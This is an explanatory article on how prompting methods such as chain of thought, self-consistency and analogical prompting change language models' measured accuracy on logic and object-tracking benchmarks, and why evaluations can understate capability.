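# How prompting methods change measured reasoning accuracy in language models, and why capability evaluations can understate what models can do

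## What a benchmark score measures and which prompting methods are compared

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Evaluators put the questions to a model, mark each response right or wrong, and report the percentage right as the model's accuracy. That accuracy depends on both the model and the evaluation protocol, which is everything the evaluator fixes besides the model and the questions. The protocol includes the wording of the prompt, whether the model may write out its reasoning before it answers, how many attempts it gets, and how a program picks the answer out of the response. In *Enhancing Reasoning with Collaboration and Memory* (Michelman, Baratalipour and Abueg, 2025), changing only the protocol raised one Google model's accuracy on an object-tracking test from roughly the level of guessing to above 90%.

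### From prompt to score

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The text it starts from is called the prompt. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In greedy decoding, the software always picks the most likely token, so the model gives nearly the same answer every time. The software can also draw tokens at random in line with their probabilities, in which case two runs on the same prompt may end in different answers. A setting called temperature then controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. Because whatever the model has written so far becomes part of its input for the next token, letting it write something before the answer can change the answer.

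A benchmark item consists of a question, a reference answer, and a rule for comparing a response with that answer. The response to item *i* gets a mark *cᵢ* of 1 if it matches and 0 if it does not. Accuracy over *n* items is the mean mark, (*c₁* + *c₂* + … + *cₙ*)/*n*. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, compute it this way for seven models, as does almost everyone else. Here, "point" means percentage point, so a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% is 10 points.

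Evaluators also choose the comparison rule. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes how the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that stopped taking new models in March 2025, scored its logic questions. Its software took whichever option letter the model gave the highest probability, so every model had an answer to every question. Michelman and colleagues let the model write freely and used a program to search the text for an answer. Their rule counts a response without a recognisable answer as wrong, so a model can score below random guessing.

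On a question with *k* options, a random guess is right 1/*k* of the time, and a score means little until it is compared with that figure. Small samples make the comparison less certain. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), a paper about writing new abilities directly into a model's weights, reports 38.0% accuracy for a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on tracking questions where chance is 33.3%. The 95% interval runs from 32.2% to 44.2%, so the result is consistent with either guessing or accuracy about ten points above chance.

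### One question, asked five ways

The following item paraphrases one that Kearns reprints from the tracking test:

> Alice starts with a yellow ball, Bob with a blue one and Claire with a pink one. Claire and Alice swap. Then Alice and Bob swap. Then Claire and Bob swap. Which ball does Bob hold at the end: yellow, blue or pink?

Working it out takes one line per swap.

| | Alice | Bob | Claire |
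|---|---|---|---|
| Start | yellow | blue | pink |
| Claire and Alice swap | pink | blue | yellow |
| Alice and Bob swap | blue | pink | yellow |
| Claire and Bob swap | blue | yellow | pink |

Bob holds the yellow ball. Answering the question requires keeping track of who holds which ball, but no outside knowledge. Anyone who misses the first swap will answer pink, which is also one of the options.

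**Direct prompting** asks for only the answer, for example by adding "Answer with the colour only" to the item. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) labelled the options with letters and ended the prompt with "Among A through C, the answer is", so that the natural continuation was a letter. Newer reasoning models write a long chain of thought by default, so they may reason before answering even when given a direct prompt.

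**Zero-shot chain of thought** prompts the model to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer, without showing it a solved example. After the item, Kojima and colleagues add "Let's think step by step." The model then writes something like the table above in sentences. In a second call, the software sends the item, that reasoning, and the words "Therefore, among A through C, the answer is", then reads the letter that follows.

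**Few-shot chain of thought** puts solved questions, with their reasoning, in front of the real one. Each solved question is an exemplar. With a single exemplar, the prompt for the three-ball item could run:

> Dan has a red cap, Eve a green one and Finn a white one. Dan and Eve swap. Then Eve and Finn swap. Which cap does Eve have? After the first swap Dan has green and Eve has red. After the second Eve has white and Finn has red. The answer is white.
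>
> Alice starts with a yellow ball, Bob with a blue one and Claire with a pink one. (The rest of the item follows.)

The prompt stops after the question, and the model tends to continue in the same pattern. For *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote eight such exemplars by hand for arithmetic problems. Michelman and colleagues normally used three, which they generated by running the model on training questions and keeping the reasoning that led to a correct answer. A related method, analogical prompting, has the model make up its own exemplars before answering the real question.

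Exemplars can pair questions with answers and show no reasoning. Wei and colleagues used a baseline prompt with exemplars of this kind, whereas the baseline of Kojima and colleagues had no exemplars. Two papers can therefore both report a gain from chain of thought but measure it against different baselines.

**Self-consistency** keeps the prompt the same but samples several independent chains of thought from one model and takes the most common final answer. If ten runs on the three-ball item give yellow six times, pink three times and blue once, the answer is yellow. The runs need some randomness, since ten greedy runs would usually all give the same answer. Michelman and colleagues used ten runs at temperature 0.7.

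**Multi-agent prompting** runs several copies of a model, or several models, on one question and combines their outputs. The copies ("agents") can have different prompts. In one version, Michelman and colleagues gave each agent its own random exemplars, so that one might see the caps example and another a puzzle about books, and then took a vote. In another, they replaced the vote with a summarizer, which is a further model call that is given the question and all the candidate solutions and asked to discuss them and give the best answer. In debate, each agent reads the others' answers, such as yellow from one and pink from another, and may revise its own over several rounds.

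Michelman and colleagues count self-consistency as the simplest kind of multi-agent collaboration. Keeping the two separate is clearer, because in self-consistency every run gets the same prompt and none sees another's work. Both also take more calls to the model than single-attempt methods. In Michelman and colleagues' set-up, a direct answer takes one call and a chain of thought takes two, so ten agents that reason step by step take twenty calls per question, and a summarizer adds two more.

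Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022, and Wang and colleagues added self-consistency in March. In May, Kojima and colleagues introduced a zero-shot version of chain of thought and called the earlier method "few-shot chain of thought" to distinguish the two. In October, Suzgun and colleagues released BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks on which they compared prompts with and without a chain of thought. Du and colleagues introduced debate in May 2023.

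### Three tests and what a guesser would score

FOLIO tests whether a model can tell if a conclusion is true, false or unknown given a set of premises. *FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the premises list six types of wild turkey, state that Tom is a wild turkey, and rule out five of the types for him. The conclusion that Tom belongs to the sixth type is therefore true, and the conclusion that he belongs to one of the other five is false. Whether Joey is a wild turkey is unknown, because no premise mentions Joey. Students and researchers wrote the 487 sets of premises and about 1,430 conclusions. They also translated each sentence into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "all", "not", "and" and "or", which let a program check the labels.

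With three possible answers, random guessing scores 33.3%. Always answering "true" is a better baseline and scores 38.5%, because 87 of the 226 conclusions in the test portion are true. This share may differ in the 204 validation questions that Michelman and colleagues used. Computer science students who knew first-order logic scored 96%, and high school and community college students scored 62%.

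The other two tests come from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks from about 450 contributors. Suzgun and colleagues included both in BIG-Bench Hard, their selection of 23 tasks on which no language model had yet beaten the average human rater.

In Reasoning About Colored Objects, the model reads a description of a scene, which sometimes changes, and answers a question about a colour, a position or a number. One item describes a nightstand with six things on it, including a black plate and a blue stress ball, and the question is what colour the stress ball is. The multiple-choice version offers 18 colours, so Kearns's rule of one divided by the number of options puts chance at 5.6%. That baseline is too low, because the item mentions only six colours and guessing among those would be right one time in six.

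The three-ball item comes from Tracking Shuffled Objects, a test with three versions that involve three, five or seven people and as many objects. Chance is 33.3% for three objects, 20% for five and 14.3% for seven, so a score of 30% could come from guessing on the smallest version but is about twice chance on the largest. Papers differ in which versions they use. Kojima and colleagues used only the three-object version, with 750 items. Kearns also has 750 items, but combines 250 from each version and lists them all as having seven options. That would imply a chance level of 14.3%, but guessing on this mixture would average 22.5%.

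Michelman and colleagues do not state how many objects their items have. Their set holds 3,750 items, five times as many as the three-object file, so it almost certainly mixes items with different numbers of objects. If the number of items grows with the number of objects (750, 1,250 and 1,750, which add up to 3,750), random guessing would score 20%. I inferred this figure from the totals, but it is the most sensible baseline for their tracking results.

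None of this is hard for the best current models. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) reported in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that leading models already scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard. They also noted that guessing scores well there, since 8 of its 23 tasks have only two possible answers. In their replacement for the tracking test, seven dancers keep trading partners, and later steps refer back to earlier ones by label. The old version is still useful for studying protocols, because anyone can check each intermediate state by hand.

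### Accuracy as a function of model and protocol

A score depends on both the model and the protocol, so let A(m, p) be the accuracy of model *m* under protocol *p* on a given test. If the protocol involves random sampling, A(m, p) is an average over runs; Michelman and colleagues repeated each condition six times. A published score is one value of this function. Comparing two models under one prompt compares their values at the same *p*, and which model scores higher can change at another *p*, as Manik and Wang found with their seven models.

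A(m, p) is also not the ability itself. Kearns makes the point with mathematics: users care whether a system can do mathematics, and a benchmark score is only evidence about that. Elicitation means adjusting the protocol so that a trained model shows the ability the evaluator wants to measure. To put a number on how much this matters for a given model, pick a default protocol p₀ and a stated set P of protocols that includes it. The elicitation gap is the best score in the set minus the default score:

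G(m, P) = max{A(m, p) : p in P} − A(m, p₀)

For example, Kojima and colleagues tested text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, on three-object tracking. It scored 31.3% with a direct prompt and 52.4% with "Let's think step by step." If P contains only those two protocols and the direct prompt is the default, the gap is 21.1 points. An evaluator who tried only the direct prompt would have measured accuracy no better than chance.

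Because the set of prompts includes the default, p₀, the gap between the best score and the default score cannot be negative. The best score also reflects chance as well as ability. At 50% accuracy on 250 items, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the best of twenty equally good prompts can score several points above the default by chance. Choosing the prompt on some of the items and scoring it on the rest removes most of this bias.

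The larger difficulty is choosing P, the set of prompts. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the same OpenAI model scored 17.7% with a direct prompt. Kojima and colleagues also tried seven misleading or irrelevant openings, such as a remark about a good restaurant nearby, and the best of them reached 18.8%. If they had stopped there, the gap would have been 1.1 points, and they could have concluded that wording hardly matters. Adding "Let's think step by step" to P raises the same model's best score to 78.7% and the gap to 61 points. Adding eight exemplars with reasoning raises the best score to 93.0% and the gap to 75.3 points.

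A gap depends on which protocols somebody tried, and a small one may just mean a poor search. Even the 75.3-point gap is a lower bound, because Kojima and colleagues did not combine the OpenAI model with self-consistency in that comparison. On the same problems, adding self-consistency to zero-shot chain of thought raised the accuracy of PaLM, a large Google model, from 66.1% to 89.0%.

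## One experiment on logic and object tracking, read in full

Michelman and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their experiment in March 2025. They wanted to build groups of agents that solve problems together and store their worked solutions for later use, and they expected written reasoning, extra agents and stored solutions to strengthen one another. Direct prompting was the baseline to beat. They did not set out to measure how far a poor prompt can understate a model's ability, but they tested the same two models on the same questions under 29 protocols, so their tables also give A(m, p) at 29 values of *p* for each model and test.

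### Design

The two models are Gemini 1.0 Pro and the much larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra, both of which Google introduced in 2023. All accuracy figures come from the validation portion of each test, which has 204 questions for FOLIO, 400 for Reasoning About Colored Objects and 750 for Tracking Shuffled Objects. The training portions, with 1,004, 1,600 and 3,000 questions respectively, only supply exemplars.

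Each cell in the results averages six runs of one combination of model, test and protocol. By default, a group has ten agents and a few-shot prompt has three exemplars. A single agent decodes greedily. Agents also decode greedily in what Michelman and colleagues call the varied-context version, where each agent has its own exemplars and the different prompts already make the answers differ.

The protocols need very different numbers of model calls. Analogical prompting, in which the model invents its own exemplars, takes one call per question, like a direct prompt, while zero-shot chain of thought takes two. A single pass over the 750 tracking questions therefore takes 750 calls with a direct prompt, 1,500 with zero-shot chain of thought, and 15,000 with self-consistency added to chain of thought. The protocol that did best on tracking also takes 15,000 calls, plus another 60,000 beforehand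 for ten agents to work through the 3,000 training questions and save the solutions that came out right.

### Accuracy and elicitation gaps

The table gives accuracy in percent. "Gap" means the elicitation gap in percentage points, with a greedy direct prompt as the default and all 29 protocols as the set P. Because the published figures are whole numbers, a gap can be off by a point.

| Test | Model | Direct | Zero-shot chain of thought | The same with self-consistency | Best cell | Gap |
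|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | Pro | 21 | 47 | 51 | 56 | 35 |
| FOLIO | Ultra | 25 | 49 | 54 | 54 | 29 |
| Colored objects | Pro | 71 | 84 | 89 | 94 | 23 |
| Colored objects | Ultra | 82 | 80 | 84 | 88 | 6 |
| Object tracking | Pro | 20 | 49 | 57 | 85 | 65 |
| Object tracking | Ultra | 16 | 78 | 83 | 93 | 77 |

The largest gap is Ultra's 77 points on object tracking. The simplest change, asking the model to think step by step (zero-shot chain of thought), accounts for 62 of those points. Self-consistency adds 5 more, and the best few-shot protocol another 10. Pro's gap on the same test is almost as large, but step-by-step reasoning adds only 29 points. Self-consistency adds 8, and the remaining 28 come only when Pro's agents also see stored solutions to other tracking questions. An evaluator who stopped at zero-shot chain of thought would have measured most of Ultra's gain but less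 than half of Pro's.

Ultra on colored objects is the exception. Its direct score is already 82%, zero-shot chain of thought lowers that by 2 points, and none of the 29 protocols raises it above 88%. The gap can therefore vary widely between tests for the same model. Ultra's is 6 points on this test and 77 on another, and an evaluator could not have predicted the 77-point gap from the 82% score.

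The gap also depends on the choice of default, so any published gap should be reported with its default. If the default is zero-shot chain of thought with a single agent, a reasonable choice for models of that period, the gaps for Pro and Ultra respectively become 9 and 5 points on FOLIO, 10 and 8 on colored objects, and 36 and 15 on tracking. Five of the six gaps shrink, while Ultra's gap on colored objects grows from 6 points to 8. The model whose tracking ability looks easier to miss changes from Ultra with a direct prompt to Pro with zero-shot chain of thought.

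### Analogical prompting

*Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced analogical prompting to get the benefit of exemplars without anyone having to write them. The prompt states the problem and asks the model to recall three relevant problems that differ from it and from one another, explain a solution to each, and then solve the original problem. The model does all of this in one response, so the problems and solutions it generated are part of its input when it reaches the original problem.

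In one example, the task is to find the probability that both pilots get fish when an airline crew of six receives three steak meals and three fish meals at random. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, first wrote three problems about drawing two or three balls or marbles of one colour from a container without putting any back. It solved each by multiplying fractions, one for each draw. It then solved the pilot problem the same way and got the correct answer, 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5. The problems it wrote had the same structure as the original, although the prompt had not named that structure.

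Yasunaga and colleagues found that having the model invent three to five exemplars worked best. Telling it to make them distinct also mattered, because some models otherwise kept repeating the same problem. They report an average gain of about 4 points over the usual chain-of-thought prompts across mathematics, programming and five BIG-bench tasks, which included colored objects but not object tracking.

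Michelman and colleagues used nearly the same prompt, with three invented exemplars. Their results, in percent, look like this next to zero-shot chain of thought:

| Test | Model | Chain of thought, one agent | Analogical, one agent | Chain of thought, ten agents | Analogical, ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | Pro | 47 | 53 | 51 | 56 |
| FOLIO | Ultra | 49 | 52 | 54 | 53 |
| Colored objects | Pro | 84 | 80 | 89 | 90 |
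| Colored objects | Ultra | 80 | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Object tracking | Pro | 49 | 36 | 57 | 46 |
| Object tracking | Ultra | 78 | 25 | 83 | 49 |

Analogical prompting gives Pro its highest score on FOLIO, and with a single agent it beats zero-shot chain of thought for both models. On colored objects, the differences are small and neither method is consistently better. Analogical prompting does badly on object tracking, where Ultra's score falls from 78% to 25%, only slightly above guessing.

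Michelman and colleagues don't explain the fall, but I can think of two possible explanations. The first is that the model has to invent and solve three swap puzzles before it starts on the real one, and any mistake in those solutions stays in its input as a bad example. The second is that the protocols obtain the answer differently. Chain of thought uses a second call just to produce the answer, whereas analogical prompting relies on the model to put its answer in a marked box, and the scoring program reads the last box. A response that goes off track before filling the box counts as wrong. Ten-agent voting raises Ultra's analogical score by 24 points and its chain-of-thought score by only 5, so single analogical responses must often have failed in ways that did not repeat from one sample to the next. That fits both explanations, and we can't distinguish between them from accuracy figures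 alone.

Other methods are just as uneven. Few-shot prompting with varied-context agents and stored solutions has the highest score in four of the main table's six rows, but Pro scores only 1% with it on FOLIO. Zero-shot chain of thought with self-consistency has the highest average across the six rows, about 70%, but is the best method in only one of them, Ultra on FOLIO. Choosing the best method separately for each row gives an average of about 78%.

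### Which model comes out ahead

Which of the two models scores higher depends on the prompting method. On reasoning about colored objects, Ultra leads Pro by 82% to 71% with a direct prompt, but Pro leads by 84% to 80% with zero-shot chain of thought and by 5 points when self-consistency is added. On object tracking, Pro leads by 20% to 16% with a direct prompt, but Ultra leads by 29 points once both models write out their reasoning.

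Across all 29 protocols, Pro leads on colored objects in 21 and Ultra in 7, with one tie. On tracking, Ultra leads in 23 and Pro in 5, also with one tie. FOLIO splits almost evenly, with Pro ahead in 16 and Ultra in 13. These counts are weak evidence of what a typical evaluator would find, because Michelman and colleagues chose the protocols to study exemplars and groups of agents, and many of the 29 are closely related. Still, on each of the three tests, an evaluator could favour either model by choosing the protocol in advance.

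Some of these reversals would not hold on a new set of questions. With 400 questions, the standard error of the difference between two scores near 80% is a little under 3 points, assuming the scores are independent. Ultra's 11-point lead with a direct prompt is nearly four standard errors. Pro's 4-point lead with zero-shot chain of thought is about one and a half standard errors and could easily be luck, while its 5-point lead with self-consistency is about two. The reversal on colored objects is probably real, but the evidence for it comes more from the self-consistency and few-shot results than from zero-shot chain of thought.

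On object tracking, the model that scores higher depends on the prompt, but only Ultra's lead is well supported. Ultra's 29-point lead is far beyond sampling error, while Pro leads by only 4 points with the direct prompt, where neither model does better than guessing. The direct-prompt result is better read as a failure to detect a large difference between the models than as evidence that Pro is better at tracking.

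In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends comparing two models more precisely by taking the difference between their scores on each question and computing the standard error of those differences. When both models tend to get the same questions wrong, much of the noise cancels. Michelman and colleagues report only averages, so readers cannot apply this method to the paper's results.

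### Scores at or below chance

The direct scores on FOLIO and tracking carry almost no information about reasoning ability. Random guessing on FOLIO's 204 three-way questions would score between about 27% and 40% in 95% of attempts. Pro scores 21% and Ultra 25%, both below that range. On tracking's 750 questions, where chance is probably about 20%, the equivalent range is 17% to 23%. Pro's score is in the middle of that range, and Ultra's, at 16%, is just below it.

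A simple model of guessing makes the loss of information plain. Suppose a model solves a share *s* of the questions and guesses the others, with a chance *g* of being right. Then its accuracy is

A = s + (1 − s)g, so s = (A − g)/(1 − g).

With *g* at 20%, the direct tracking scores give an *s* of zero for Pro and slightly below zero for Ultra. The step-by-step scores give 36% for Pro and 73% for Ultra. Ultra's *s* is about twice Pro's when the models work step by step, but a test that required immediate answers would not show this difference.

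Guessing does not explain scores clearly below chance, such as Pro's 21% on FOLIO. A model that always gives the same answer can score below a third if that answer is rarely correct. In the test portion described by Schoelkopf and colleagues, only 61 of 226 conclusions are labeled "unknown", so always answering "unknown" would score 27%. The scoring program may also have missed correct answers, since on FOLIO it reads only the last word of the response. Michelman and colleagues do not report how often models repeated one answer or how often the program missed correct ones.

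The paper also doesn't print the direct prompt, though its appendix has all the others. This matters because a direct prompt does not always prevent reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, looked at 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from writing out its working. On tracking, Pro and Ultra scored so low that any working they wrote evidently did not help them. On colored objects, Ultra's 82% is far above the one in six expected from guessing on a typical item, and some of it could come from unrequested reasoning. If so, the 6-point gap would understate how much written steps help Ultra on this task.

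### What the error bars leave out

Every figure in the published tables has a plus-or-minus value of two standard deviations across the six runs. Michelman and colleagues treat the questions as fixed, so the variation comes from random sampling and from which exemplars a run drew. Greedy direct prompting shows hardly any variation. Ultra's 82% on colored objects, for example, has an error bar of zero because all six greedy runs gave the same score.

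These error bars are useful for spotting unstable protocols. In one few-shot cell with self-consistency, Ultra's tracking accuracy is 54 ± 97, which can only happen if some runs scored near 100% and others near zero. But the error bars do not measure how much the score would change with another 400 questions of the same kind. The usual standard error for that, with accuracy A on n questions, is √(A(1 − A)/n). At 82% on 400 questions it is 1.9 points, so the 95% interval is about 78% to 86% where the paper reports ± 0. On FOLIO, a score near 50% has an interval of about 7 points either way, which is larger than the 2-point difference between Pro and Ultra under zero-shot chain of thought.

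Even an interval of 7 points either way is too narrow for FOLIO, because its questions are grouped by story. Each story is a set of premises with about three conclusions, so the 204 validation questions come from roughly 70 stories, and a model that misreads a story may get all of its conclusions wrong. In the worst case, where a model always gets either all or none of a story's conclusions right, the standard error grows by a factor of √3 and the interval becomes 12 points either way. Miller gives formulas for such clustered data. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, clustered standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones that evaluators typically report.

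None of this casts doubt on the main tracking result. With 750 questions, the scores of 16% and 78% have a sampling error of at most 3 points, or 6 if the tracking questions are also heavily clustered. But most of the small differences in the tables, and nearly all of those on FOLIO, are too uncertain to rank methods by.

The best-cell column has its own bias, since it reports the highest of 29 scores and uses the same questions to choose the best cell and to score it. Some of Ultra's 6-point gain on colored objects may therefore be luck, since its best cell scored 3 points above the next best. On tracking, five of Ultra's 29 cells scored 90% or more, so its 93% is not a single lucky result.

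Michelman and colleagues report a single tracking score across questions of all lengths. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the task as having as many swaps as people, so the 750 questions probably mix chains of three, five and seven swaps. Pro's 49% could mean that it gets about half the questions right at every length, or that it solves nearly all the short ones and does little better than guess on the long ones. An evaluator would need separate scores for each length to know how far the model can follow a changing situation.

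### Two models from 2023

Both models belong to one family, which Michelman and colleagues list as a limitation. Results from other models of the period support the direction of the effect more than its size. On three-object tracking, Kojima and colleagues found that the step-by-step prompt raised the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 31.3% to 52.4%. When they used a plainer phrase to extract the answer, the score rose from 29.7% to 52.9%, so in that case at least, the gain did not depend on how they asked for the final letter.

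Prompting changed FOLIO scores less for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Schoelkopf and colleagues measured 61.3% with no exemplars, 64.2% with eight, 68.9% with chain of thought and 69.5% with self-consistency. The best general prompting method they tried, which has the model explore several lines of reasoning as a branching tree, reached 70.0%. That is about 9 points above the score with no exemplars, compared with gaps of 35 and 29 points for the two Gemini models. The comparison is rough, because the questions come from a different portion of the test and the basic prompt may have let GPT-4 reason before answering. But GPT-3.5-turbo also scored 53.1% with no exemplars, about the same as the Gemini models' best scores. The direct scores of 21% and 25% on FOLIO therefore probably reflect something about the direct prompt or its scoring, as well as how hard the logic was for models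 of that generation.

These scores are now out of date. Kazemi and colleagues observed that by 2025 the latest model evaluation reports no longer included BIG-Bench Hard, because leading models scored too high on it. Repeating the experiment on current models would also require a different baseline. Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of three leading developers now reason by default and no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off, so an evaluator can't fill in the "Direct" column for them just by leaving out "Let's think step by step."

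## Why written steps matter most for tracking objects

When Gemini 1.0 Ultra could write out its reasoning, its object-tracking score rose by 62 points, while its score on colored objects barely changed. The most likely reason is how a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, computes each token.

A transformer passes every token through the same fixed stack of layers. Within a layer, each position can use what the layer below computed at that position and all earlier ones, so the model can process a long prompt in parallel. But a result can only feed into higher layers. If each calculation needs the result of the one before, the chain cannot have more steps than the model has layers.

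Writing out steps gets around this limit, because each token the model produces is fed back into the first layer. A model with 40 layers that answers immediately can do at most 40 layers of computation in sequence. If it writes 70 tokens before answering, it can do up to 71 × 40 = 2,840.

### Following the swaps

In the three-ball item, Alice starts with yellow, Bob with blue and Claire with pink. Claire and Alice swap, then Alice and Bob, then Claire and Bob. A model that writes its steps can apply the first swap and write "Alice pink, Bob blue, Claire yellow". It needs only that line and the second swap to write the next line, and after the third swap it can read off the colour of Bob's ball. Each line requires only finding two names and exchanging their colours, so a hundred swaps would take a hundred lines, but no line would be much harder to write than the first.

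A model that has to answer at once must do all of this in its layers before it produces its first token. It could apply the swaps in order, using at least one layer for each. It could also work backwards from the question. Bob got his last ball from Claire, who took no part in the second swap and got her ball in the first from Alice, who started with yellow. Working backwards, the model follows one ball instead of three, but it still has to do the lookups in sequence.

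A faster way is to combine neighbouring swaps. Together, the first two swaps move Bob's ball to Alice, Claire's to Bob and Alice's to Claire, and the model could work out this combined move without knowing any colours. Eight swaps would become four combined moves, then two, then one, taking three rounds instead of eight. A thousand swaps would take ten rounds. The model must keep the moves in order, because doing the first two swaps in the opposite order would leave Bob with the blue ball.

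### What a fixed stack can compute

Complexity theorists describe this kind of limit with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path, and so the time it needs if gates work in parallel wherever they can. Four classes of problem matter here, each containing the one before, and in the first three the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input:

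- AC⁰ allows AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs, but the depth must stay the same however long the input gets.
- TC⁰ adds gates that output the majority of their inputs. This makes it possible to count, and to add up a long list of numbers, at constant depth.
- NC¹ allows only gates with at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Combining swaps in pairs fits in this class.
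- P contains everything an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering:

| Written steps for a prompt of length *n* | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems that need very little memory |
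| About *n* | At least everything a finite-state machine can do |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

A finite-state machine has a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them as it reads each symbol. When five people hold five objects, the states are the 120 possible arrangements, and each swap moves the machine from one to another. The number of written steps has to grow with the number of swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal could not find a reasoning problem on which a merely logarithmic number of steps would help.

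These results assume that the numbers inside the model have a precision that grows with the logarithm of the text length, which is just enough to point to any position. Merrill and Sabharwal make three more assumptions for their claims about what written steps make possible: an idealised form of attention, a rule that a position cannot attend to itself, and a slightly generalised version of the usual normalisation step. Their claims about limits don't need these extra assumptions. The positive results show only that suitable weights exist, and training may never produce them.

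In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached similar conclusions for models that, like real ones, store every number in a fixed number of bits. Without written steps, such a model can solve only problems in AC⁰. With *T* steps, and internal vectors whose size grows with the logarithm of the input length, it can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can solve.

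They also trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks. One was addition modulo a number, which parallel computation handles easily. The other three, including the composition of permutations, seem to need serial computation. On these, models without a chain of thought needed very many layers or failed altogether, while models with one succeeded with a few layers. Since each model learned its task from examples made for that task, prompt wording can't explain this result.

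### Three objects and five objects

The theorems apply less directly to the benchmark than it may seem. With only three people, there is a shortcut. Number Alice 0, Bob 1 and Claire 2, and count modulo 3, so that 3 is the same as 0 and −1 the same as 2. A swap that leaves out person *k* moves the ball at position *x* to position 2*k* − *x*. After three swaps that leave out *k₁*, *k₂* and *k₃*, the ball is at

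2(*k₃* − *k₂* + *k₁*) − *x*.

In the example, the swaps leave out Bob (1), then Claire (2), then Alice (0). A ball that starts at *x* therefore ends at 2(0 − 2 + 1) − *x* = −2 − *x*, or 1 − *x* modulo 3. The yellow ball starts at 0, so it ends at 1, which is Bob. Any number of swaps gives a sum of this form with alternating signs, which a constant-depth (TC⁰) circuit can compute.

Nobody knows such a shortcut for five or more objects. Composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so a constant-depth method for it would make TC⁰ and NC¹ the same class. Merrill and Sabharwal's claim that written steps add power at linear length therefore depends on the assumption that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which most complexity theorists believe.

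The assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ was apparently still unproved in early December 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI had released by 7 October, and a proof of the assumption is not among them. In November, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof does not supply a technique for separating traditional complexity classes. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, thinks a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. Such a proof would not by itself settle whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

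Li and colleagues' limit for fixed precision does not depend on the open question, because mathematicians have proved that AC⁰ circuits cannot count modulo 2 or 3. Under this limit, models cannot track even three objects through long enough chains. But Li and colleagues also note that, in practice, a single layer is enough to learn whether a count is odd or even, so fixed precision does not seem to be what limits models at ordinary lengths.

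A larger gap between theory and benchmark is that the theorems are about inputs of unlimited length, while the tracking test probably stops at seven swaps. The theorems don't rule out a model with dozens of layers following seven swaps in one pass. Yet OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored at chance on the three-object version with a direct prompt. A constant-depth method exists for that version with any number of swaps, so the failure reflects what the model had learned in training. The theorems explain why writing out steps helps so generally, and why adding layers alone can't keep up as chains get longer, but they don't explain a particular low score.

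### Which tasks gain

If written steps help mainly by providing serial computation, the gains should be largest on tasks with long chains of dependent steps. In *To CoT or not to CoT*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) pooled published comparisons of chain of thought with direct answers and ran their own comparisons with 14 models on 20 datasets. They found large gains on mathematics and symbolic reasoning and much smaller gains on other tasks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, chain of thought made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

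Sprague and colleagues trace much of the gain from chain of thought to symbolic execution, which means carrying out a procedure correctly rather than choosing one. Object tracking is nearly all execution, since the procedure is obvious from the question. Writing down the steps makes execution more reliable, but models still make mistakes. Sprague and colleagues also found that models using chain of thought did worse than a symbolic solver, a program that carries out formal steps exactly.

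More recent models show a similar pattern. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a starting score for each of three people and a list of gains, losses and transfers, then asked for one person's final score. Under the main prompt, the models had to reply with only the number, in at most 16 tokens. None of the models used a reasoning mode, and the newest, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025.

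The models answered 84.9% of single-step arithmetic questions correctly, but 31.7% of questions with three to seven updates. When Hou and colleagues asked for written steps and allowed 512 tokens, accuracy on those questions rose to 88.0%. All 18 models improved, and 12 of them got all 60 questions right.

Part of the low score comes from the token limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero because it started to explain and reached the limit before answering, and three other models also had most of their answers cut off. Without those four models, accuracy still rises from 38.7% to 84.6%, so most of the effect remains.

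Without written steps, accuracy fell as the lists grew longer, from 44.4% at three updates to 0.8% at a hundred. At each length from fifty updates up, no model got more than 2 of 20 questions right. GPT-5.2, the best model, answered 56 of the 60 questions with three to seven updates correctly, but only 21 of the 140 with ten to a hundred.

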